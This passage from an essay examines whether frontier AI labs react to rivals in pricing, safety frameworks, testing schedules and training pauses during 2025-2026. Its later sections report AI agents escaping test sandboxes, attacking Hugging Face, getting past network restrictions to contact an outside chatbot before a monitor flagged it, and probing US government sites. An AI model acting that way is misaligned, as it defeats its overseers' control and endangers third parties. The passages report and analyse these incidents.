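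OpenAI's price cut for o3 is harder to interpret. On 10 June 2025, less than two months after launching the model, OpenAI lowered its price by 80 per cent, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said it had made the system serving o3 more efficient and had not changed the model. The new price was close to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at $1.25 for input and $10 for output. But Google had published that price before o3 came out, so OpenAI knew about it when it set o3's original price. OpenAI may have reacted late, after seeing how many customers preferred Gemini. It may also have set a high price at first because it was short of computing power, and lowered it once it could serve more people.

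Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's o3 price cut with one of its own. Its best model, Claude Opus 4, stayed at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens until Opus 4.5 replaced it five months later at a third of the price. If the lower price was a response to cheaper rivals, a test of list prices in the weeks after the o3 cut would have missed it.

### The cuts of summer 2026

On the marketplace, the list prices of models sold by their own developers changed about once a year in 2024 and four times a year in 2026. In *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, Woolf (2026) describes the changes at the two companies and considers it reasonable to assume that they were reacting to each other. The table lists the main changes.

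| Date in 2026 | Change | Type | Dollars per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | Existing model | 1 / 6 to 0.20 / 1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancels a planned rise for Claude Sonnet 5 | Existing model | Stays at 2 / 10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | Existing model | 5 / 30 to 4 / 20 |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 | New model | 10 / 50, the same as Fable 5 |
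| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra | New model | 10 / 50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 | New model | 4 / 20, against 5 / 25 for Opus 5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol | New model | 2 / 10, against 4 / 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The table leaves out the price of cached input, which is text the model has processed earlier in a conversation. Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5 for new input and output, but Anthropic cut the cached rate by 75 per cent. A price index built from input and output prices would not show this cut, even though Woolf estimates that cached text accounts for nearly all the token costs of coding agents, which reread the whole conversation at every step.

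The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*, Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 per cent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same list price.

OpenAI's cut of 30 July came only three weeks after it introduced the models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to efficiency. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, helped rewrite the software that runs it, which reduced the cost of serving it by 20 per cent, and made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Even if the two gains were separate, they would lower costs by only about 30 per cent. OpenAI also cited years of earlier improvements, but it already had those when it set Luna's original price.

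Most of the 80 per cent cut therefore probably came out of OpenAI's profit margin. If costs fell by 30 per cent, OpenAI still made money on Luna at the new price only if serving it had originally cost less than 29 cents per dollar charged. That is possible. Zhang and colleagues compared what developers of open-weight models charge with the cheapest price at which other companies run the same models. Across daily comparisons, the developer's price was a median of about 3.7 times the cheapest, but this varied widely between developers. Alibaba typically charged almost six times the cheapest price, and DeepSeek only about 1.1 times.

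OpenAI's choice of which prices to cut also suggests that it was reacting to rivals. It cut the price of Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 per cent and that of Terra, the middle one, by 20 per cent, and left Sol's unchanged. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* says the cheaper Luna competes directly with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and with Chinese models. Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task without the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) also describes pressure from cheaper Chinese models. If a saving on Sol had been the main cause, one would expect Sol's price to fall first.

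However, DeepSeek's V4 Flash had cost $0.14 and $0.28 since April. If OpenAI was reacting to that price, it was one it had already known about when it launched Luna, as with o3. OpenAI may have felt pressure from DeepSeek, but a month after OpenAI's cut, DeepSeek evidently felt free to raise the price of V4 Flash to nearly four times its previous level.

### Plans that changed

The best evidence that a lab reacted to rivals in 2026 comes from two price increases that Anthropic announced and then postponed. The announcements let outsiders compare what the company planned with what it did.

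When Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June, it called the price of $2 and $10 temporary. On 10 August, eleven days after OpenAI cut the price of Luna, Anthropic made that price permanent. It may have been responding to OpenAI's cut, but customers had also given Sonnet 5 mixed reviews, and a lab may drop a planned increase because a model isn't selling. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) states that promotional prices are not list prices, so a researcher using list prices would see a cut on the day the promotion became permanent, while one using the prices customers actually paid would see no change.

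In the other case, Anthropic had planned to make subscribers pay separately for Fable 5 from 12 July, but it extended their access by a week shortly after OpenAI included GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard subscriptions. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) calls the extension a likely response to pricing pressure. Willison (2026) agrees, but notes that Anthropic originally said it was restricting access because computing power was limited, and that it had postponed the date before. It could instead have extended access again because it had enough chips.

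### 22 September 2026

On 22 September Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and a new Luna within hours of each other. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) reports that both companies said their running costs had fallen and they were passing the savings on to customers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were "engaged in a price war" that was reducing their ability to profit from AI.

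Both explanations can be right. Lower costs let a lab cut its price, and competition affects how much of the saving it passes on. Suppose a model costs $4 to run and sells for $10, and its running cost falls to $3. A lab that keeps its percentage margin will lower the price to $7.50, whether or not it has rivals. If it charges $5, its margin drops from 60 to 40 per cent, and costs alone do not explain the cut. Kharazian's claim is about margins, so testing it requires figures for running costs, which neither company gave for these models.

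Lower running costs seem enough to explain the list price of Opus 5.5, which was 20 per cent below that of Opus 5. Anthropic said the new model needed less computing to run, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that typical work would cost about 40 per cent less, partly because the model used fewer tokens. Making a model more efficient takes longer than an afternoon, so Anthropic must have done that work before it saw OpenAI's announcement. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also claims that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work. If so, Anthropic cut the list price of that level of capability by 60 per cent in three weeks without changing the price of Fable 5.1.

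OpenAI's cut was larger. GPT-6 Sol cost half of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price, and a third to two-fifths of its July price. But a new model can be much cheaper to run than the old one, so the size of this cut means less than that of the cut to Luna, where the model stayed the same. Woolf also found GPT-6 Sol disappointing, and OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

Neither company had time on 22 September to respond to the other except by changing a price at the last minute, and nobody has produced evidence that either did. We can learn more from the prices than from the timing. Until August, OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input on all three GPT-5.6 models, while Anthropic charged five times as much. Starting with its price cut of 21 August, OpenAI used Anthropic's ratio for every new price it set for Sol and its later models. That cut brought GPT-5.6 Sol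 to $4 for input and $20 for output, and Anthropic set the same prices for Opus 5.5 a month later. OpenAI then priced cached input for GPT-6.1 Sol at 5 per cent of the normal input price, the same proportion as for Opus 5.5 and half the proportion OpenAI had charged a week before.

Costs at the two companies are unlikely to have led them to the same ratios so quickly. Labs like round numbers, so some of these matches may be accidental, but together they suggest that each company considers the other's prices when setting its own. That is a reaction in how a lab structures its prices, but it doesn't show that overall prices would have been higher without the rival.

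### Separating rivals from falling costs

The timing and size of a price cut, and the choice of models it covers, each help show whether a lab is reacting to a rival, but all three can mislead when the lab cuts the price of a new model or reacts to a price its rival set months ago. A comparison with labs that have no close rival would be more convincing. Cheaper chips and better software for running models become available to many developers at about the same time, so if they explain the cuts, prices should also fall for models with no near substitute, such as one that is unusually good at a specialised task. If rivals explain the cuts, prices should fall mostly where a comparable model has just appeared at a lower price.

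Nobody seems to have done this properly for AI models. The closest attempt is the comparison after R1's release, in which the models with the largest price gap to V3 became somewhat cheaper and those with the smallest gap became more expensive. But a large price gap doesn't necessarily mean close competition, since the most expensive models may have had customers who would never have considered DeepSeek.

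A proper comparison would also have to include price increases, though few people would call them a price war. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that Google planned to raise the introductory price of Gemini 4 Argon on 1 December to $4 and $20, the same as Opus 5.5. A lab that raises its price because its rival charges more is reacting to that rival just as much as one that cuts its price because its rival charges less.

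## Do rivals change a lab's safety practice?

Several frontier labs have included provisions about rivals in their safety rules, and at least once a lab seems to have hurried its safety tests because of a rival's plans. There is also some evidence that labs copy good practices from each other, though mostly ones that take little effort.

Some people predict that a lab afraid of losing customers will test less and launch with weaker safeguards, and that its rivals will follow. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that the world was already "witnessing a race to the bottom". Others predict that a lab with good safeguards will push its rivals to match them, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". Both predictions could be right about the same lab if it copies easy precautions but drops burdensome ones when a rival gets close.

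Researchers had to use budgets and old records to infer how Cold War governments reacted to their rivals. Some AI labs have published in advance how they would respond to a rival. These plans are in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a lab tests for and the safeguards it requires.

### Rules that mention rivals

The best-known rule that lets a lab change its safety requirements in response to a rival is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The rule covers models with "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, and a Critical model could help an expert create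 a dangerous new one.

OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

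The argument for the rule is that if OpenAI's model refuses to help with a weapon, the user can turn to the rival's, so strict safeguards at OpenAI prevent less harm than before. But this is true only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to get. OpenAI would judge whether the two models were comparable, and it would have a commercial reason to say that they were.

Suppose two labs have this rule and each blocks 95 per cent of attempts at serious misuse. A third lab, without the rule, launches an equally capable model that blocks 60 per cent. If the first two decide that weakening their safeguards would hardly change the overall risk, both may drop to 65 per cent. Neither can then cite the other to justify going lower, because their safeguards are comparable. But if the third lab drops to 30 per cent, both may weaken their safeguards again. The rule therefore stops labs that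 adopt it from lowering each other's standards, but allows the least careful lab to lower the standard for everyone.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such change. That is only weak evidence that rivals have had no effect, because under the framework they can also influence ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on those models. A careless rival could therefore lead them to accept weaker safeguards without OpenAI invoking the rule or announcing anything.

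Anthropic wrote such a rule before OpenAI did. In October 2024 it added a footnote to its framework saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its own framework, published the same month, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed could count for less. The labs may have copied the idea of allowing looser safeguards from one another, though labs with the same worry could easily have thought of it separately.

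### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. The revised policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic no longer promises to take the latter steps if other companies don't. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

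In a post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the revision: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide some of the highest safeguards. The research institute RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

A lab with no rivals would also have struggled with ambiguous tests and impossible security standards, but it could have kept its promise by pausing and accepting some delay. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore seems to have given up its pledge to pause because of its rivals, while the problems with tests and security standards explain why it expected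 the pledge to become a problem soon.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the situation in which a careful lab pauses while careless ones press on "has not yet arisen". No reckless launch had provoked Anthropic to change its rules. It changed them because of what it expected its rivals to do, much as McNamara's planners had prepared for Soviet missiles that did not yet exist. Forecasts of this kind are also hard to check, particularly when they free the company making them from an expensive promise.

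The new policy contains three commitments about competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
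| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

All three would make Anthropic more careful, and the second and third are a written commitment to race to the top. But none of them covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the case Anthropic says it fears. If it decides to go ahead in that case mainly because its own models add little to the danger, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

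A lab that weakens a safety promise does not necessarily act less safely. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever applied any of the three commitments. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy that November. But the newspaper's headline was about Anthropic's own advances in AI, not a competitor's actions.

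### Less time for testing

The clearest case of a rival affecting a lab's safety tests is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date set by its leaders. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that staff had been given nine days, and that executives had wanted to launch before the conference to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

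If the Journal's unnamed sources were right, OpenAI's executives based their own deadline on the date of Google's conference, so they were reacting to something Google was expected to do. It is harder to say how much testing OpenAI would have done without the conference. Staff might have had several more weeks, or the executives might have chosen another date that was just as tight.

By April 2025 the complaints were more general. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In that month's framework, OpenAI acknowledged that it was launching models more often and needed tests that could keep up. It planned to rely on automated tests and check them with slower "deep dives", such as trials by human experts.

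OpenAI attributed the faster pace to reasoning methods, which can improve a model with less new training. If so, technology reduced the time available for each model. But a lab that can improve its models every month does not have to launch every improvement, and fear of falling behind is one likely reason it would.

The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of safety, since an automated test may find as much in an hour as people once found in a week. But some tests can't be hurried. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. If new models arrive faster than the results, a lab will know less about each model at launch, even if it never cuts a test.

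Labs also loosen their own rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced its teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. It also admitted finishing its latest round three days late.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated the safeguards that same month. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have been struggling to meet its own standard before a launch, but it did not give that as a reason, and nothing connects the change to a particular competitor.

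A case from 2026 is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic had promised to report on the sabotage risk of any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That February, it launched Opus 4.6 just before OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, and it published the report five days after its own launch. Anthropic may have launched before it was ready to publish in order to beat OpenAI. It may equally have finished the analysis in time and needed a few more days to prepare a public version.

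### Did other labs copy Anthropic's framework?

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both companies to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months.

Three months is long enough for a lab to write such a document in response to a rival's, but governments were also asking for these documents. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own about a week before the Paris one. Companies responding only to the summits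 might have chosen much the same dates.

The law has since become a stronger shared reason for labs to publish safety frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now require them from developers of the most capable models. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI would probably have published it even if no other lab had published a framework voluntarily.

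Or perhaps it wouldn't, because the early frameworks helped governments decide what to require. GovAI describes them as a foundation for the laws in all three places. If so, Anthropic changed its rivals' practice partly by influencing legislators. That doesn't show that competition pushes labs to improve, since the law would apply equally to a lab that ignored its competitors.

The contents of the frameworks are better evidence of copying than their dates. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced "Capability Reports", on what a model can do, and "Safeguard Reports", on the protections around it. Six months later OpenAI adopted documents with almost identical names. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that they parallel Anthropic's. In another footnote, it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its own criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

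OpenAI was unusually open about learning from a competitor, but only its Safeguards Reports were new. Its Capabilities Reports were the "Preparedness Scorecard" it already produced for its models, under a new name. Writing a report is also a small burden for a lab compared with delaying a launch. Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards is similarly limited, since it applies only to measures that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost.

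Using filters to block help with biological weapons is a more expensive practice. Anthropic says some companies have adopted filters like those it introduced under ASL-3. However, several labs' models became knowledgeable about biology at around the same time, so each lab might have needed such filters whatever Anthropic did.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Withholding a model from the public is one of the most expensive precautions a lab can take, so it would be a good test of a race to the top. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities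 before its public release.

Landolt and colleagues show that a lab may have good reason to restrict an AI model as Anthropic did even if it has no rivals. In their model, a single lab chooses when to give a new AI system to defenders, who repair software, and when to give it to attackers. If another lab later restricted a model in the same way, it would not necessarily be copying Anthropic.

Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have more to do. They must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out, and then wait for people to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it. Suppose each side, using the new AI, has a 50 per cent chance per week of completing any of these tasks, except sending out the patch, which always takes a week. On average, an attacker is ready after 4 weeks and the patch goes out after 7. With the old AI, the chance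 is 25 per cent, and the averages are 8 and 13 weeks.

Giving the new AI to both sides speeds both up, but the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender has it, the patch goes out after an average of seven weeks and the attacker is ready after eight. Landolt and colleagues find that this head start is best for defenders and also for the lab, even after subtracting the lab's losses from delaying the public launch. Their estimates of how much AI helps each side come from a panel of language models, so the general argument is more convincing than any particular length of delay.

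Other labs might therefore have restricted such a model without Anthropic's example. OpenAI had already released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. A government could also have asked several labs to let it test their models before release. Showing that a lab copied Anthropic would require evidence that it had planned a general release and changed the plan after seeing what Anthropic did with Mythos. If a lab began restricting models no better at hacking than ones it had previously sold to the public, that would also suggest copying.

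A rival can also make a restricted release less attractive. If another lab is about to offer an equally capable model to everyone, attackers will soon have one anyway. The first lab's restriction then gives defenders a shorter head start, and the lab still loses sales. We should therefore expect labs that believe their rivals are close behind to choose shorter restrictions, or none.

### When a rival makes a lab wait

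Competition does not always make companies launch sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI product now or test it privately and perhaps launch later. If a firm launches now, everyone learns whether its product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it isn't. The first firm to launch a safe product keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

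Here is an example that follows their equations. A firm that has the market to itself earns $1 billion in each of two periods if its product is safe, and loses $4 billion if it is not. The product has a one in four chance of being unsafe. The two firms' products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and if both firms sell at the same time, they share the profits or losses. The table shows each firm's expected profit, in millions of dollars, in two markets. In the first, a firm that launches alone keeps 90 per cent of the market later, and private tests catch every unsafe product. In the second, it keeps 55 per cent, and the tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe products.

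| Choice in the first period | First mover keeps 90%, tests catch everything | First mover keeps 55%, tests catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both launch | 250 each | 250 each |
| Only one launches | 425 for the firm that launches, 75 for the one that waits | 163 for the firm that launches, 338 for the one that waits |
| Both wait | 375 each | 195 each |

In the first market, launching is better whatever the rival does, so both firms launch. They expect to earn $250 million each, although they would have earned $375 million each if both had waited and tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the second market, waiting is better whatever the rival does, because a firm that waits can learn from its rival's launch whether its own product is safe and loses little of the market by arriving late. Neither firm launches, since each hopes the other will take the risk, and both earn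 less than if they had launched together.

In an intermediate case, where tests catch everything but the first mover keeps 75 per cent of the market, each firm will launch if it expects the other to launch and wait if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute early launches in such cases to fear of missing out. A rumour about a rival's plans could then start a race, which makes labs' efforts to find out about each other's launches more worrying.

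Waiting is a mistake for the firms in the second market, but it may still be better for the public. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe product does far more harm to the public than the firms have to pay for, it is generally best for society if neither firm launches early.

The model's assumptions also matter. A company can switch off an AI model on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A rare or hidden danger may also take years to appear after a launch, in which case a lab that waits learns little from its rival's experience.

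It isn't clear which of the two markets is more like the one for frontier models. In the marketplace records that Zhang and colleagues studied, frontier models soon lost ground to newer ones, which suggests a weak first-mover advantage. Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that private testing misses a good deal. Both findings would favour waiting, but customers in that marketplace switch unusually easily, and labs have kept launching models every few weeks. Labs may simply think the risk is small. In the theoretical model, firms launch immediately, with or without a rival, if an immediate launch is profitable on average.

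The model in Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) leaves out learning from rivals, so competition can only bring launches forward. Each firm's product improves and becomes safer with time, but the first to launch takes most of the market. In Qi's worked example, a firm that has already lost the race has no reason to hurry and takes as long to launch as it would without a rival. If labs behave this way, we should see them cut tests short before an expected rival launch, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o, and not after one.

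Release dates alone would not show whether labs are racing or waiting to learn from rivals. If a lab launches two weeks after a rival's trouble-free launch, it may have rushed to catch up, or it may have held back a finished model until the rival's experience reassured it. A lab that rushed would probably have tested for less time than it had planned, while one that held back would have finished its tests and then waited. The lab's original schedule would help to distinguish the two cases.

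A rival's failure would be even more informative. Suppose a lab has to withdraw a model because people are using it to attack hospitals. If a second lab with a similar model has been waiting to learn from its rival, it should delay its launch and run more tests. If it is mainly racing for customers, it should keep to its schedule or launch sooner, while the rival's customers are looking for a replacement. The comparison works best with similar models, since other labs learn little about their own products from a failure caused by one company's careless security. Investigators would also need to check whether a government had asked the second lab to wait.

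## When one lab holds back, do the others?

A lab that responds to a rival's launch may still ignore a rival's pause. A launch can take customers away within weeks, so the other lab loses money until it responds. A pause in training doesn't hurt the other lab, which can use the time to catch up or pull further ahead, much as the Soviet Union kept building while American strategic spending fell. Evidence about launches and prices therefore can't show whether labs hold back when a rival does.

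More direct evidence comes from the second half of 2026, when the heads of leading labs called for slower development and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work. The labs matched each other's statements within hours and in one case matched a disclosure within weeks. Nobody has shown that one lab's pause in training led another to pause, but labs reveal so little about their training that such a response could easily have gone unnoticed.

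### What the labs held back

In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together. None of them promised to slow down first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government got involved.

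| Date in 2026 | Step | What it held back | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing | At once |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | Development | At once |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training | Training | At once, though the pause may have begun earlier |
| 12 September | Heads of four leading labs endorse slower development | Nothing yet | At once |
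| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Training | 25 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | At once |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on safety | Nothing | At once |
| November | Anthropic pauses general release of new advanced models | Release | November |
| November to January | Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model | Training | 30 November |

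OpenAI's first pause followed a test of hacking ability in which its models broke out of the systems meant to isolate them and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also slowing down its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. OpenAI cited both problems on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), this was a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards.

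Rivals therefore knew of the pause by 18 August. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 two weeks later, on 1 September, so it did not visibly hold back a release in return. The launch is weak evidence about whether Anthropic slowed its training, since the company must have trained most of that model before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic reportedly held back some training at about this time. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests in July and August and found three cases in which models had escaped the test environment. The company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze part of its reinforcement learning set-up and paused non-essential training.

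This is the closest case to a matched pause, but the newspaper presents it as a remedy for Anthropic's own incidents. Returned restraint would mean that Anthropic slowed down because OpenAI had. Anthropic may have looked harder for escapes because of the accident at OpenAI, but then it was reacting to the accident and would probably have done the same if OpenAI had kept training.

### The pause of 20 September

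OpenAI's second pause began when an AI agent in a test environment got round the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. An automatic monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, but kept ChatGPT running as usual. It announced the pause on 25 September and later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had ended the pause on 1 October.

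The public thus knew about the pause for only six of its eleven days. Anthropic's launch on 22 September came before the announcement, so it is not evidence that Anthropic ignored the pause. OpenAI also launched new models that day, two days after it had stopped training, so a lab's releases are a poor guide to whether it is training.

Even after 25 September, a rival that wanted to hold back too had little chance to do so. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which might have meant days or months. A rival that waited a week to find out would have missed the pause.

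The government was putting conflicting pressure on all the labs. Members of Congress wanted them to slow down, and OpenAI had disclosed, hours before announcing the pause, that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. But President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China.

On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at tasks, which OpenAI needed to balance against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that AI executives were to meet Trump the next day. The meeting gave OpenAI a political reason to look careful, but Jain's explanation is specific enough to be believable. Anthropic paused the general release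 of its new advanced models in November, but nothing published connects that decision to OpenAI's.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

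### Matching words

The heads of the labs agreed with each other much faster than their companies changed course. Berkowitz (2026) reports the timing in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m.

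Musk's statement was almost certainly a reaction to the essay, because it quoted Amodei and because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman's case is less clear. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said days earlier that labs might need to slow down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by 11 September Altman had discussed with OpenAI's staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. In an interview that day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. The essay probably determined when Altman spoke, but he had already come round to the idea.

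Amodei was partly reacting to OpenAI as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that every frontier company should act as if that incident had happened to it. An accident that frightens every lab is a shared cause of restraint, and there were others. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists an Anthropic report on attempts to use Claude for work that could help build biological weapons, and growing alarm among scientists and the public. An Anthropic researcher had also resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have hoped to avoid harsher rules by endorsing restraint first.

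The statements were followed by a fall in AI shares the next week, but they committed no company to a date or an amount. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt.

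In the essay, Anthropic also promised to give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, whatever other labs did. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is good evidence of a reaction, because OpenAI took up a competitor's specific proposal within four days. Giving evaluators this access need not slow either company down, however. The White House accord then asked all six signatories for outside auditors, so it is harder to attribute anything they did later to Anthropic's example.

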